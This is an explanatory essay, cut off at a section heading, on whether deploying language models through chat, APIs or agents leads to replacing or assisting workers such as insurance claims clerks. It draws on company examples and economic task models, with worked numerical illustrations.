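# Does the way a model is deployed decide whether it replaces or assists workers?

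## What are the deployment channels, and what counts as replacing a worker?

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that read and write text. People use them at work in several ways. An employee can type questions into a chat window. A company can connect its own software to the model, which then processes documents without anyone watching. Or someone can give the model a goal and access to files, email and other programs, and leave it to work for an hour. Economists and AI developers have begun to ask whether these differences matter for employment, because a model seems to assist a clerk when it answers questions but looks like a substitute when it does the clerk's work overnight.

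A company can deploy the same model through more than one channel. In January 2026 the German insurer Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to PYMNTS's *Allianz Taps Anthropic to Help Deploy AI Throughout Its Insurance Business*, the two companies planned to put Claude on an internal platform open to everyone at Allianz and to build custom agents for multi-step work such as claims processing.

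The three main routes, or deployment channels, are chat, APIs and agents. In chat, a person exchanges messages with the model and decides what to do with each reply. An API (application programming interface) lets other software call the model, often with no person reading each exchange. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's API as a way for customers to build Claude into their own products, paying per token (a fragment of text) instead of a flat subscription. An agent is a model that plans and takes many steps with tools, for minutes or hours, after one instruction. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, whose exchanges are often short and self-contained. Agents take on delegated work, which here means whole tasks handed to the model with little further human input.

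### The clerk's job as a list of tasks

Insurance claims clerks are a convenient example because insurers already use AI in ways that resemble all three channels. The 2000 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* groups workers with similar duties into one occupation, even if their job titles differ. So a claims analyst at one firm and a claims technician at another both count as "insurance claims and policy processing clerks". The Bureau counted 256,700 of these jobs in the United States in 2024.

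A task is one specific duty within a job. The standard American list of tasks is in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, each linked to exactly one occupation. O*NET marks a task as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and 3.0 on importance, and as "supplemental" otherwise. For the clerk, O*NET's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks* lists 26 tasks. They include reviewing claim forms for completeness, contacting policyholders for missing information, checking what a policy covers, calculating the amount of a claim and sending it on for payment or investigation. Some are outdated, such as retrieving cancellation cards from a file.

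Researchers rely heavily on this list to match AI use to occupations. But the file of task statements doesn't record how many hours each task takes, so an occupation in which AI can do half the tasks has not necessarily lost half its work.

### One claim, three channels

Suppose a burst pipe ruins a kitchen floor, and the householder sends her insurer a claim form and four photographs but no plumber's invoice.

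With a chat window, the clerk opens the claim himself, pastes in the policy wording, asks the model whether it covers burst pipes, and then asks for a polite email requesting the invoice. He starts every exchange, reads every reply, and ignores any answer that looks wrong. He can stop the model by closing the window. Allianz has used a similar tool, the Insurance Copilot, since 2024, first for motor claims in Austria. Claims handlers ask it questions, and it summarizes the file and compares invoices with the description of the incident. The handler verifies the information and decides on coverage and payment. Its designers intended it for complex claims, but handlers also began using it for simple jobs such as drafting emails.

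With an API pipeline, an engineer writes a program that sends each incoming form to the model without the clerk starting anything. The model labels each form complete, incomplete or suspicious. The program then passes the complete claims on for payment, emails the householder about her invoice and puts the suspicious claims in the clerk's queue. Most of the checking happens in advance, when the engineer and the claims manager decide how high the model's confidence must be for a claim to skip the queue. Somebody may also audit a sample afterwards. The clerk can overrule the model on claims that reach him, but only whoever runs the software can stop it on the rest.

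Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany has a pipeline roughly like this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes software that extracts the text from an uploaded invoice and AI models that check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to a person. In 2025, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically.

An agent gets a single instruction, to settle the claim, and access to the policy database, an email account and the payment system. It looks up the coverage, writes to the householder for the invoice, reads it, works out the amount, and either orders the payment or refers the claim to a person. The clerk may give the instruction, or the householder may trigger it by filing the claim. The insurer decides who checks the agent's work, and could require a signature before any money moves or have the clerk review only claims that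 went wrong. The clerk can stop the agent if the insurer has given him the controls, but it may already have sent a letter or made a payment by the time he steps in.

Allianz has used AI agents on small claims in Australia since July 2025. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an imaginary customer whose food spoils in a power cut. When she files a claim online, seven agents process it. One plans the work, five handle data security, coverage, the weather record, fraud and the payout amount, and the last audits the others and writes a summary. This takes less than five minutes, and a human employee then makes the payment decision.

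Allianz's Australian agents carry a claim through every step, but a person still decides each payment. Its German pipeline does a simpler job and settles about half its claims with no person involved. Both accounts come from the company, which has an interest in sounding careful, but they fit the argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. A limited agent can therefore run unattended on easy work, while a very capable one has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper's five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The handler with the copilot is close to an operator, and the employee who signs off the spoiled-food claims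 is closer to an approver.

### Where the labels blur

Users of some chat products can start an agent without leaving the chat window. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and classed 12 of them, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, as "chat applications with agentic tools". To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things in its environment as well as converse. Allianz's copilot also resembles an agent in that it picks its own tools for each question. The word "agent" is also used broadly. According to Allianz's *AI at Work*, the company's internal experimentation platform has produced more than 30,000 "AI agents", but probably few of them work alone for hours.

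A model deployed through an API can also hold a conversation with its user. Travelers, a large American insurer, uses OpenAI's API to run a voice assistant that takes the first report of a car accident by phone. OpenAI (2026) describes the assistant as fully autonomous and reports that 85–90% of the customers who use it complete their filing that way. The assistant runs through an API, the caller experiences a chat, and OpenAI's description would suit an agent. According to Travelers' *New intelligent voice capability enhances the customer experience*, the caller can also switch to a live specialist at any point.

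When a customer talks at length with a call center's model, the exchange can look like collaboration, but the model is doing work that an employee would otherwise have done. The deployment channel is only the route by which the model reached the work, so how much anyone delegated to the model has to be measured separately.

### Four meanings of "replacement"

People use "replacement" for at least four different events. The narrowest is a delegated session, in which a user hands the model a whole task. An automated task is one that AI now does routinely and that a person used to do or would have done. A lost or unfilled job is a position that one employer cuts or leaves vacant. The broadest is lower labor demand, which means that employers across the economy want to hire less human labor at a given wage. Usage studies add to the confusion by labeling delegated sessions "automation", because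 the label describes a conversation and is weak evidence about anyone's duties.

Any of these can happen without the next. Suppose the clerk tells a chat assistant to write a complete letter explaining why the insurer will not pay for the floor. He has delegated the session, but no task has moved from him to the machine if he throws the draft away and writes his own, or if he would never have found time to write the letter himself.

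Now suppose the pipeline permanently takes over checking forms for completeness. AI has automated that task, but the clerk still has 25 others on O*NET's list. If checking took each of the office's 20 clerks six hours of a forty-hour week, the insurer has gained 120 hours a week, the working time of three people. It can use those hours to work through the backlog without cutting any jobs, or it can leave the next three vacancies unfilled.

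Job cuts are easy to overlook when an employer makes them by leaving vacancies unfilled. Claims clerks belong to a broader group, financial clerks, that held about 1.2 million jobs in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the group to shrink by 5% over the decade to 2034 but still to have about 102,200 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labor force. That is roughly one job in twelve every year, so an employer can cut its staff considerably without dismissing anyone. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of young workers has fallen behind in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, mainly because of reduced hiring.

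A company can eliminate a position and keep the worker who held it. In January 2026, Travelers chief executive Alan Schnitzer told analysts that the company's claim call center staff had shrunk by a third and that its four centers would become two, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). A month later, Travelers said it was training call center employees and moving them into "more strategic roles", the publication reported. A smaller call center can mean dismissals, unfilled vacancies or transfers, and the center's headcount alone is not enough to distinguish them. The voice assistant does not explain the fall, because it had gone live only the week before Schnitzer spoke. Travelers already had other automation, including straight-through processing. More than half of its claims were eligible for it, and customers chose it about two-thirds of the time.

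Jobs lost in one occupation can also coincide with growth elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 9,500 fewer claims clerks in 2034 than in 2024, a fall of 4%, and expects productivity-enhancing technology to limit demand for them. It projects that total employment will grow 3% over the same decade. A newer projection to 2035, in O*NET's *Browse by Industry*, also shows the occupation declining.

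Jobs can also be lost when nobody has delegated any tasks to AI. Suppose chat lets each of the insurer's 20 clerks, who still check every reply, handle 25% more claims. If the number of claims stays the same, 16 clerks can do the work of 20, which puts four jobs at risk. If faster service wins the insurer enough new customers, it may need all 20 clerks, or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or reduce employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand is, meaning how much more people buy when the price falls.

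It also matters whose task it was. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that a technology's distributional effects depend more on which workers' tasks are automated than on automation as such. They write that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". For example, the copilot's summary of a file helps the claims handler, but if a clerk used to write that summary, it also automates the clerk's task.

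### "Augmentation" and the two claims to test

"Augmentation" has a difficulty of its own. In usage studies it means that AI helps a person who still performs the task. Growth theorists already had a formal use for "labor-augmenting" technical change, which is technology that multiplies the effective quantity of labor in the production function:

$$Y = F(K, A L)$$

In economics, technology is labor-augmenting when output $Y$ depends on capital $K$ and on labor $L$ multiplied by the level of technology $A$. If $A$ rises by 25%, 16 clerks supply as much effective labor as 20 did before, but the definition doesn't determine whether the employer will want to keep the other four. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the labels from Anthropic's usage data, including "augmentation", in earlier versions of their paper. They now write "complementary usage" to avoid confusion with the economic term.

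The idea that deployment decides what happens to workers rests on two claims. The first is that people delegate whole tasks to a model more often through APIs and agents than through chat. Appel and colleagues provide partial evidence for this, having classed 77% of sampled API transcripts as automation, against about half of chat conversations. The second is that employers who use a model through an API or an agent end up wanting fewer workers than those who give the same model to staff as a chat assistant. Appel and colleagues expect something similar, writing that automation built into company systems is likely to bring "more significant changes in the labor market", including new forms of work as well as fully automated tasks. This is a forecast from a company that sells both chat and API access, and the transcripts behind it contain no headcounts.

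## When does automating a task reduce demand for workers?

People who expect APIs and agents to eliminate more jobs than chat assume that employers want fewer workers once a machine takes over some of the workers' tasks. Economists usually examine that assumption with a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) sets out the standard version, in which two other forces can offset the fall in demand for workers.

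### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Suppose that handling insurance claims consists of ten tasks, and that people do six of them and software does four. In the simplest version of the model every task earns the same share of the industry's value added (its revenue minus what it spends on bought-in goods and services). If value added is 100 million dollars, workers receive 60 million. In general:

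$$\text{wage bill} = \text{value added} \times \text{labor share}$$

Now software takes over one of the six tasks. Through what is called the displacement effect, the labor share drops from 60% to 50% and, if nothing else changes, the wage bill drops to 50 million.

The insurer switched to software to save money, and lower costs allow lower prices. Customers then usually buy more, so the industry needs more of every task, including the five that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. In the example, value added would have to grow by 20%, to 120 million, to return the wage bill to its original level. A technology that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces can't produce that much growth. It causes the full displacement effect with almost no productivity effect, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call it a "so-so" technology.

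The last force is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, someone may now have to investigate complaints about the software's decisions. If that task replaces one of the software's tasks among the ten, the labor share returns to 60%. In the model, new tasks always raise both the labor share and labor demand, whereas automation lowers the labor share and can either raise or lower labor demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to infer how strong each force had been. They attributed the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

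According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that were new since 1970. Those jobs pay more because they require new and scarce expertise, so there is reason to doubt that a displaced claims clerk will get one.

A chat assistant that speeds up a clerk's work can put jobs at risk even if it doesn't take over any tasks, as it did at the insurer whose 20 clerks each handled 25% more claims. The number of jobs at risk depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

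### A 30% saving in human time

Suppose AI cuts the human time needed for each unit of output by 30%. Labor is the only cost, wages stay the same, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers, so the price also falls by 30%. How much more they buy depends on the elasticity of demand, $e$, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If $e$ is constant, the quantity sold is multiplied by $0.7^{-e}$. Each unit needs only 0.7 times as much labor as before, so total labor demand is multiplied by:

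$$0.7 \times 0.7^{-e} = 0.7^{\,1-e}$$

| Elasticity of demand | Change in quantity sold | Change in labor demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

An industry with 100 workers would therefore need about 84 if elasticity were 0.5 and about 120 if it were 1.5. Demand for workers falls when elasticity is below one and rises when it is above one.

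The formula doesn't depend on how the firm saved the time. A chat assistant might let clerks finish every claim in 30% less time. Or an agent might settle 30% of the claims alone while the clerks handle the rest at their old speed. If claims are all alike, the average human time per claim falls by 30% in both cases, so the insurer wants the same number of clerks in either case. Yet a usage study would probably label the first case augmentation and the second automation. Some newer models include the AI's autonomy as a variable, and in those the two cases can lead to different demand for clerks.

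### What happens without the simplifying assumptions

Labor is rarely the only cost. Suppose it makes up half the price and the other costs per unit don't change. A 30% saving in labor then cuts the price by only 15%. At an elasticity of 1.5, labor demand falls by about 11% ($0.7 \times 0.85^{-1.5} \approx 0.89$) instead of rising by 20% as in the table. Elasticity would have to be about 2.2 for employment to hold steady. This matters for insurance, where much of the premium goes toward paying claims.

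Firms may also keep part of the saving as profit. If labor is the only cost and the firm passes only half of the saving on to customers, the price again falls by 15% and labor demand by 11%. If it passes on nothing, customers have no reason to buy more, and the firm needs 30% less labor whatever the elasticity.

Suppose the AI's own cost adds a tenth of the old price to every unit. With the same 30% saving in human time, the price falls by 20%, and an industry with an elasticity of 1.5 needs about 2% fewer workers. If the AI saves 70% of human time, the price falls by 60% and the same industry needs 19% more workers. If it saves 99%, the industry needs 73% fewer. The price can't fall below the cost of the AI, so sales eventually stop growing fast enough to make up for the work lost from each unit. Elastic demand can therefore protect employment when AI saves much of the human time, but not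 when it saves nearly all of it, which seems to me the best reason in this arithmetic to worry about delegation.

Elasticity can also change as prices fall. In *Automation and jobs*, the economist James Bessen points out that American jobs in cotton textiles and steel grew alongside rapid automation for a century or more before the sharp losses began. In a column for the World Economic Forum (2019), he attributes the reversal to changing demand. When a product is expensive, many people want more of it than they can afford, so a price cut greatly increases purchases. Once most of them have what they want, further cuts add little, elasticity drops below one, and the kind of automation that used to create jobs starts to eliminate them. An elasticity estimated at today's prices may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after AI has made a service much cheaper.

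The effect on jobs also depends on which firms cut their prices. An insurer that undercuts its rivals can win many customers even if people buy hardly any more insurance overall. It may hire while its rivals cut staff, so hiring at firms that adopt AI is weak evidence about employment in their industry.

When demand for labor falls, part of the effect is lower pay or worse jobs rather than fewer jobs. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of workers have informal jobs without legal protections. In their model, cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers when it substitutes for them, so more people take informal jobs, but it expands formal employment when it complements those workers.

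### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on an occupation depends heavily on which of its tasks are automated. They assume that each worker must be able to do all the remaining tasks, and that experts can do inexpert work but non-experts can't do expert work. Automating the easy tasks then leaves a harder job that fewer people qualify for, and those who do earn more. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers wages.

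Their main example compares two occupations that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping but still solved problems, while inventory clerks did much less record checking but still counted and stocked goods. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

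Two occupations are weak evidence, and the growth of warehousing and retail could account for many of the extra inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations, comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each had lost or gained. They scored a task's expertise by its vocabulary, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of specialized knowledge. Losing inexpert tasks tended to go with higher wages and lower employment, and losing expert tasks with the opposite. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment tending to fall in occupations that lost more tasks than they gained.

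Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote a rival explanation for what happened to the accounting clerks. Each clerk may have become so productive that fewer clerks could meet all the demand for bookkeeping. Their model excludes this because it assumes an elasticity above one. That assumption looks doubtful for claims clerks, since cheaper claims handling won't cause customers to have more burst pipes.

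By the expertise argument, the effect on workers also depends on whether the model takes over easy or hard tasks, in either channel. An API pipeline that checks forms for completeness removes one of the claims clerk's easier tasks and may leave fewer, better-paid clerks. A chat assistant that explains what a policy covers takes over some of the harder work, even though the clerk reads every reply. The insurer might then hire less experienced people at lower pay.

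Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this last effect "simplification", meaning that a task comes to require less skill, and model it separately from automation and augmentation. They estimated their model from American workers' careers and used language models to rate how AI might change each task. In their simulations, simplification accounts for most of the change in relative wages, while automation and augmentation have little effect on them. Administrative occupations such as financial clerk also decline sharply in the simulations.

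In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% and the gap between high and low earners narrows. When they add the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for less skilled workers, average wages rise by only 0.3% and the gap narrows less.

### When one worker's loss is another's opening

A technology can also remove the need for a scarce skill, so that people without it can do the job. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model a firm that needs two tasks done in equal amounts. Only skilled workers do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Splitting the job between two people wastes effort, so before AI the firm hires only skilled workers to do both tasks.

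In a made-up example that satisfies the model's conditions, 100 skilled workers each earn up to 1.0 per shift, and 200 other people earn 0.6 elsewhere. AI then takes over the first task. Dividing the work between person and machine reduces output by 40%, and the AI costs 30% of what is left. A worker who now spends the whole shift on the second task generates $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.84$. The industry can employ all 300 people at that wage, and its total pay rises from at most 100 to 252. The 200 newcomers earn 40% more than before, while a skilled worker who used to earn 1.0 earns 16% less.

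The paper's best-known example is the London taxi. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test of the city's streets called the Knowledge, and most have studied for three or four years. Digital maps now give the same ability to anyone with a phone. Those maps, combined with apps that match drivers to passengers, opened the trade to people who hadn't memorized the streets. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb note that the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and that by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

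That comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because the Knowledge is a London test, the headcounts are American, and many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week. More importantly, the original drivers still lost. The paper acknowledges that taxi drivers' wages have fallen, and a driver who spent four years learning the streets gains nothing from what new drivers earn. In the model, skilled workers can lose even if the firm never deploys the AI, because the threat of using it weakens their position in pay negotiations.

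The gains to everyone else aren't guaranteed either. The model's total of 252 assumes that workers receive everything left over after the firm has paid for the AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say it is an open question whether the AI's owners will have enough market power to keep that money. If there is no pool of less skilled workers waiting to enter, adoption can lower wages. They call this outcome the "Turing Trap", a term from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

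### OpenAI's attempt to combine the factors

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have relied on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) also asks whether lower prices would increase demand enough to absorb the time saved, and whether the work still needs a human for legal reasons or because it depends on physical presence or a personal relationship.

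Richmond sorts more than 900 occupations into four groups. Jobs at high automation risk have high exposure, little need for a human and too little extra demand. Jobs that will "reorganize" need a human, but demand won't grow enough to keep everyone employed. For example, a legal requirement to use a lawyer guarantees that there will be lawyers, but there may be fewer of them if each one handles twice as many cases. Jobs that could grow have high exposure and elastic demand. The rest face less immediate change.

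| Group | Share of US jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time reflected in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The last column is an estimate that compares how often a task turns up in work-related ChatGPT conversations with how much working time the task takes in the economy. Richmond treats the heavy use in high-risk jobs as support for the framework. But use is almost as heavy in the jobs that could grow, so usage can't distinguish the occupations that AI threatens from those it might help. That distinction depends on the other two measures, both of which come from OpenAI's own language models.

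To estimate elasticity, Richmond asked a model how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two or three years if the price fell by 10%. The estimates for teachers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45 (ignoring the minus sign). Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with published research, but the published figure for teachers in Wisconsin is 0.72. The report describes elasticity as the least directly observed part of the framework and warns that the four groups are not forecasts of job losses.

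The placement of individual occupations is also unreliable. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should put them in the group that could grow. But OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a shorter account of the same framework, uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganize.

Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026) puts the median occupation's elasticity in Europe at about 0.7. In the simple formula, a 30% saving in human time would reduce labor demand by about 10%. If these estimates are roughly right, demand growth would offset only part of the labor saved in the typical occupation.

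Unemployment has not yet risen most in the group that the framework rates as high-risk. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the American unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in that group and by 0.6 points in the group that should see the least change. This is a weak test of the framework because Richmond assigned unemployed people to the occupation they last held. Graduates who never found a first job have no last occupation, so the figures can miss a fall in entry-level hiring. The usage data are also incomplete, because they cover consumer ChatGPT conversations but not the software that companies build on OpenAI's API.

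## Does theory predict different effects from AI that acts alone and AI that advises?

If all claims are equally hard and all clerks equally able, an insurer wants the same number of clerks whether it uses an agent or a chat assistant, as long as both save the same amount of human time. In other economic models, problems differ in difficulty, people differ in knowledge, and AI can either do the work or only help with it. These models predict different effects for the two kinds of AI, mostly on who gets hired and what they earn, and the predictions depend heavily on who has to check the AI's work.

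### When AI can only answer questions

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) starts with firms in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to an expert. In a claims office, clerks would settle routine claims and refer unusual ones to a senior adjuster. Each question takes some of the expert's time, so an expert can support more workers if those workers know more.

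AI then becomes available as computing power that any firm can rent, and every copy has the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can work on problems itself and answer workers' questions, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions.

Much of the difference comes from the price of AI advice. Autonomous AI can earn money by working alone, so a firm using it as an adviser has to pay at least what it would earn that way. Non-autonomous AI can only advise. Since the model assumes that computing power is abundant compared with human time, some of that computing power sits idle and the price of advice falls to zero.

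The table shows what people earn in the model, using the same parameter values as the paper's charts. People's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them, and answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem. "Basic" AI can solve 42.5% of problems and "advanced" AI 85%. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average |
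|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

Whether AI is basic or advanced, the least knowledgeable people do better if it can only advise, and the most knowledgeable do better if it can act on its own. Ide and Talamàs prove this generally in their model. Basic autonomous AI competes with the least knowledgeable for routine work and draws the best experts away to supervise machines. Experts gain from cheap machine workers but can face competition from an AI that only advises.

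Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because no computing power sits idle, but part of that output goes to the computers' owners. In these examples, people as a group earn more from basic AI when it is autonomous and more from advanced AI when it can only advise.

Nobody in the table is out of work, because Ide and Talamàs assume there are more problems than people and machines together can take on. Their model therefore predicts a lot about pay but little about the number of jobs. In an extension, they assume there is more computing power than the available work can use, and everyone who knows less than the autonomous AI becomes unemployed. An insurer receives a limited number of claims, so the extension may better describe a single claims office, although its clerks could still look for work elsewhere.

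### Who checks the answers?

The AI in that model sometimes fails to solve a problem, but it never presents a wrong answer as correct. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of error. The firm in its model also has junior workers and experts, and it pays people to check the AI's output.

A small office shows how their model works. It receives 100 problems an hour, and each takes a junior an hour. Experts can solve everything and earn twice as much as a complete novice. A junior who can solve a share $x$ of the problems alone earns $1+x^2$ times the novice wage and takes every other problem to an expert, which uses half an hour of the expert's time. The wage cost per problem is:

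$$(1+x^2) + 2 \times 0.5 \times (1-x)$$

More knowledgeable juniors cost more but ask fewer questions. Total cost is lowest at $x = 0.5$, so the office hires 100 juniors who can each solve half the problems, plus 25 experts.

Now AI takes over the easiest 40% of problems and gets one in ten of them wrong. A junior needs 12 minutes to check each answer and 54 minutes to redo a wrong one, so an automated problem still takes about 17 minutes of human time. The office needs 72 juniors instead of 100, and the cost becomes $0.716(1+x^2) + (1-x)$, which is lowest at about $x = 0.70$. Better-qualified juniors save as many referrals as before, but the office pays the higher wage to fewer people, so it raises its entry requirement. Xu and colleagues also assume that juniors must know enough to check everything the AI does, which can raise the requirement further.

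Under augmentation, juniors still work on every problem, but AI lets them answer 40% of the problems they couldn't have solved alone. They can't judge those answers, so an expert checks and corrects them, which takes 15 minutes on average, compared with 30 for a full consultation. Because gaps in a junior's knowledge now cost the firm less, the firm can hire juniors who know less, and the best value of $x$ falls to 0.40.

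| How the office uses AI | Juniors | Problems a junior can solve alone | Experts | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50% | 25 | |
| AI does the easiest 40%, juniors check | 72 | 70% | 15 | −22% |
| AI helps juniors with harder problems | 100 | 40% | 24 | −6% |
| Same help, and familiar problems go 25% faster | 88 | 61% | 15 | −13% |
| AI answers juniors' questions, experts check | 100 | 25% | 34 | −1% |

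Every row assumes 100 problems an hour. The automated office would need 100 juniors again only if customers brought it 40% more work.

The second and third rows match the paper's best-known result, that automation leads firms to hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, while augmentation lets them relax their requirements. Xu and colleagues suggest that the measured fall in junior employment reflects firms' choice to automate and is not an inevitable result of AI.

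The fourth row makes me doubt how widely that result holds. The main model assumes that an assistant helps juniors with unfamiliar problems but doesn't speed up their work on familiar ones, which is an odd assumption for a chat assistant. Xu and colleagues relax it in an appendix and find that large speed gains reverse the result. In this office, a gain of about 13% is enough to reverse it. When juniors solve familiar problems faster, it becomes worth hiring people who are familiar with more problems, so augmentation also leads to fewer and better-qualified juniors.

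In the last row, the AI answers juniors' questions in place of an expert, although an expert still reviews the finished work. Xu and colleagues call this automation at the expert level. Ide and Talamàs would call it non-autonomous, because it only gives advice. Despite the conflicting labels, both papers predict that AI that answers juniors' questions opens jobs or raises pay for people who know little.

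### One check for several steps

The office checks every answer separately. An agent can do several steps in a row before anyone looks, and Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, examine what that changes. They treat production as a sequence of steps. A step is augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if the result goes straight into the next AI step. A run of AI steps with a single check at the end is a chain. If the final result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain, so the expected human time is:

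$$\frac{\text{time for one check of the last step}}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

where $q_i$ is the AI's chance of getting step $i$ right.

In one of the paper's examples, with its figures interpreted here as minutes, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 minutes for three steps, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it has the person do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time in total. If AI does all three in a chain, the person does a four-minute check, repeated 3.9 times on average, for a total of 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step, even though AI usually gets it wrong and a person could do it in less time on its own, because doing it by hand would break the chain.

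The order of the steps also affects whether the firm uses AI. Another example has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the work takes 24.2 minutes, even though an exposure score would be the same in both cases.

In this theory, an agent can change which steps are worth delegating even if its model is no more capable than the one in a chat window. Using records of Claude use and documented business processes, Demirer and colleagues found that steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, which gives the theory some support. But the test treats augmented and automated steps alike, so it can't show that firms are doing fewer checks.

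The savings depend on two generous assumptions about the checker. One is that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues note that some extra time wouldn't change the logic, and in the three-step example the check could take about nine minutes instead of four before the firm would do better without a chain.

The other assumption, that the checker catches every failure, worries me more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in user studies that people reviewing an agent's work missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the three-step example, 74% of attempts fail. If the checker misses just one failure in ten, 22% of the work the firm accepts is wrong. The firm might not notice, because the recorded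 human time would fall from 15.6 minutes to about 12.

Demirer and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues about what a checker needs to know. In the chain model, a worker needs only the skill to verify the final output, so a firm may be able to hire someone less skilled. In the office model, the checker must be able to solve the problems that the AI solved. Each model seems right about some work. A clerk can confirm that a payment matches an invoice without knowing any insurance law, but needs that knowledge to judge a coverage decision. Whether automation raises or lowers entry requirements may depend on which kind of checking is left for workers.

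### What if AI can check its own work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the scarce input, because the cost of machine work is falling quickly while human time is fixed. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently, and adds that somebody must still accept responsibility for high-stakes work. Both objections to using AI to check AI are weaker where an independent test exists, such as whether two totals match.

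If self-checking worked perfectly, the office's two main results would still hold and would be stronger. With automation, it would hire 60 juniors who can each solve 83% of problems, and about 8 experts. With augmentation and no speed gain, it would hire 100 juniors who can each solve 30%, and 21 experts. But the jobs that checking provides would disappear. Once AI can do 80% of the problems, the automated office needs about 43 people if humans check and correct the work, and 20 if they don't.

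Perfect self-checking would also remove the reason for chaining AI steps together. A single AI step would no longer need a human check, so it wouldn't matter which steps came before or after it. Imperfect self-checking that raised the AI's success rate would instead make longer chains worthwhile. Ide and Talamàs's results would still hold, because their AI never needed checking.

### Does the firm choose the mode, or do costs choose it?

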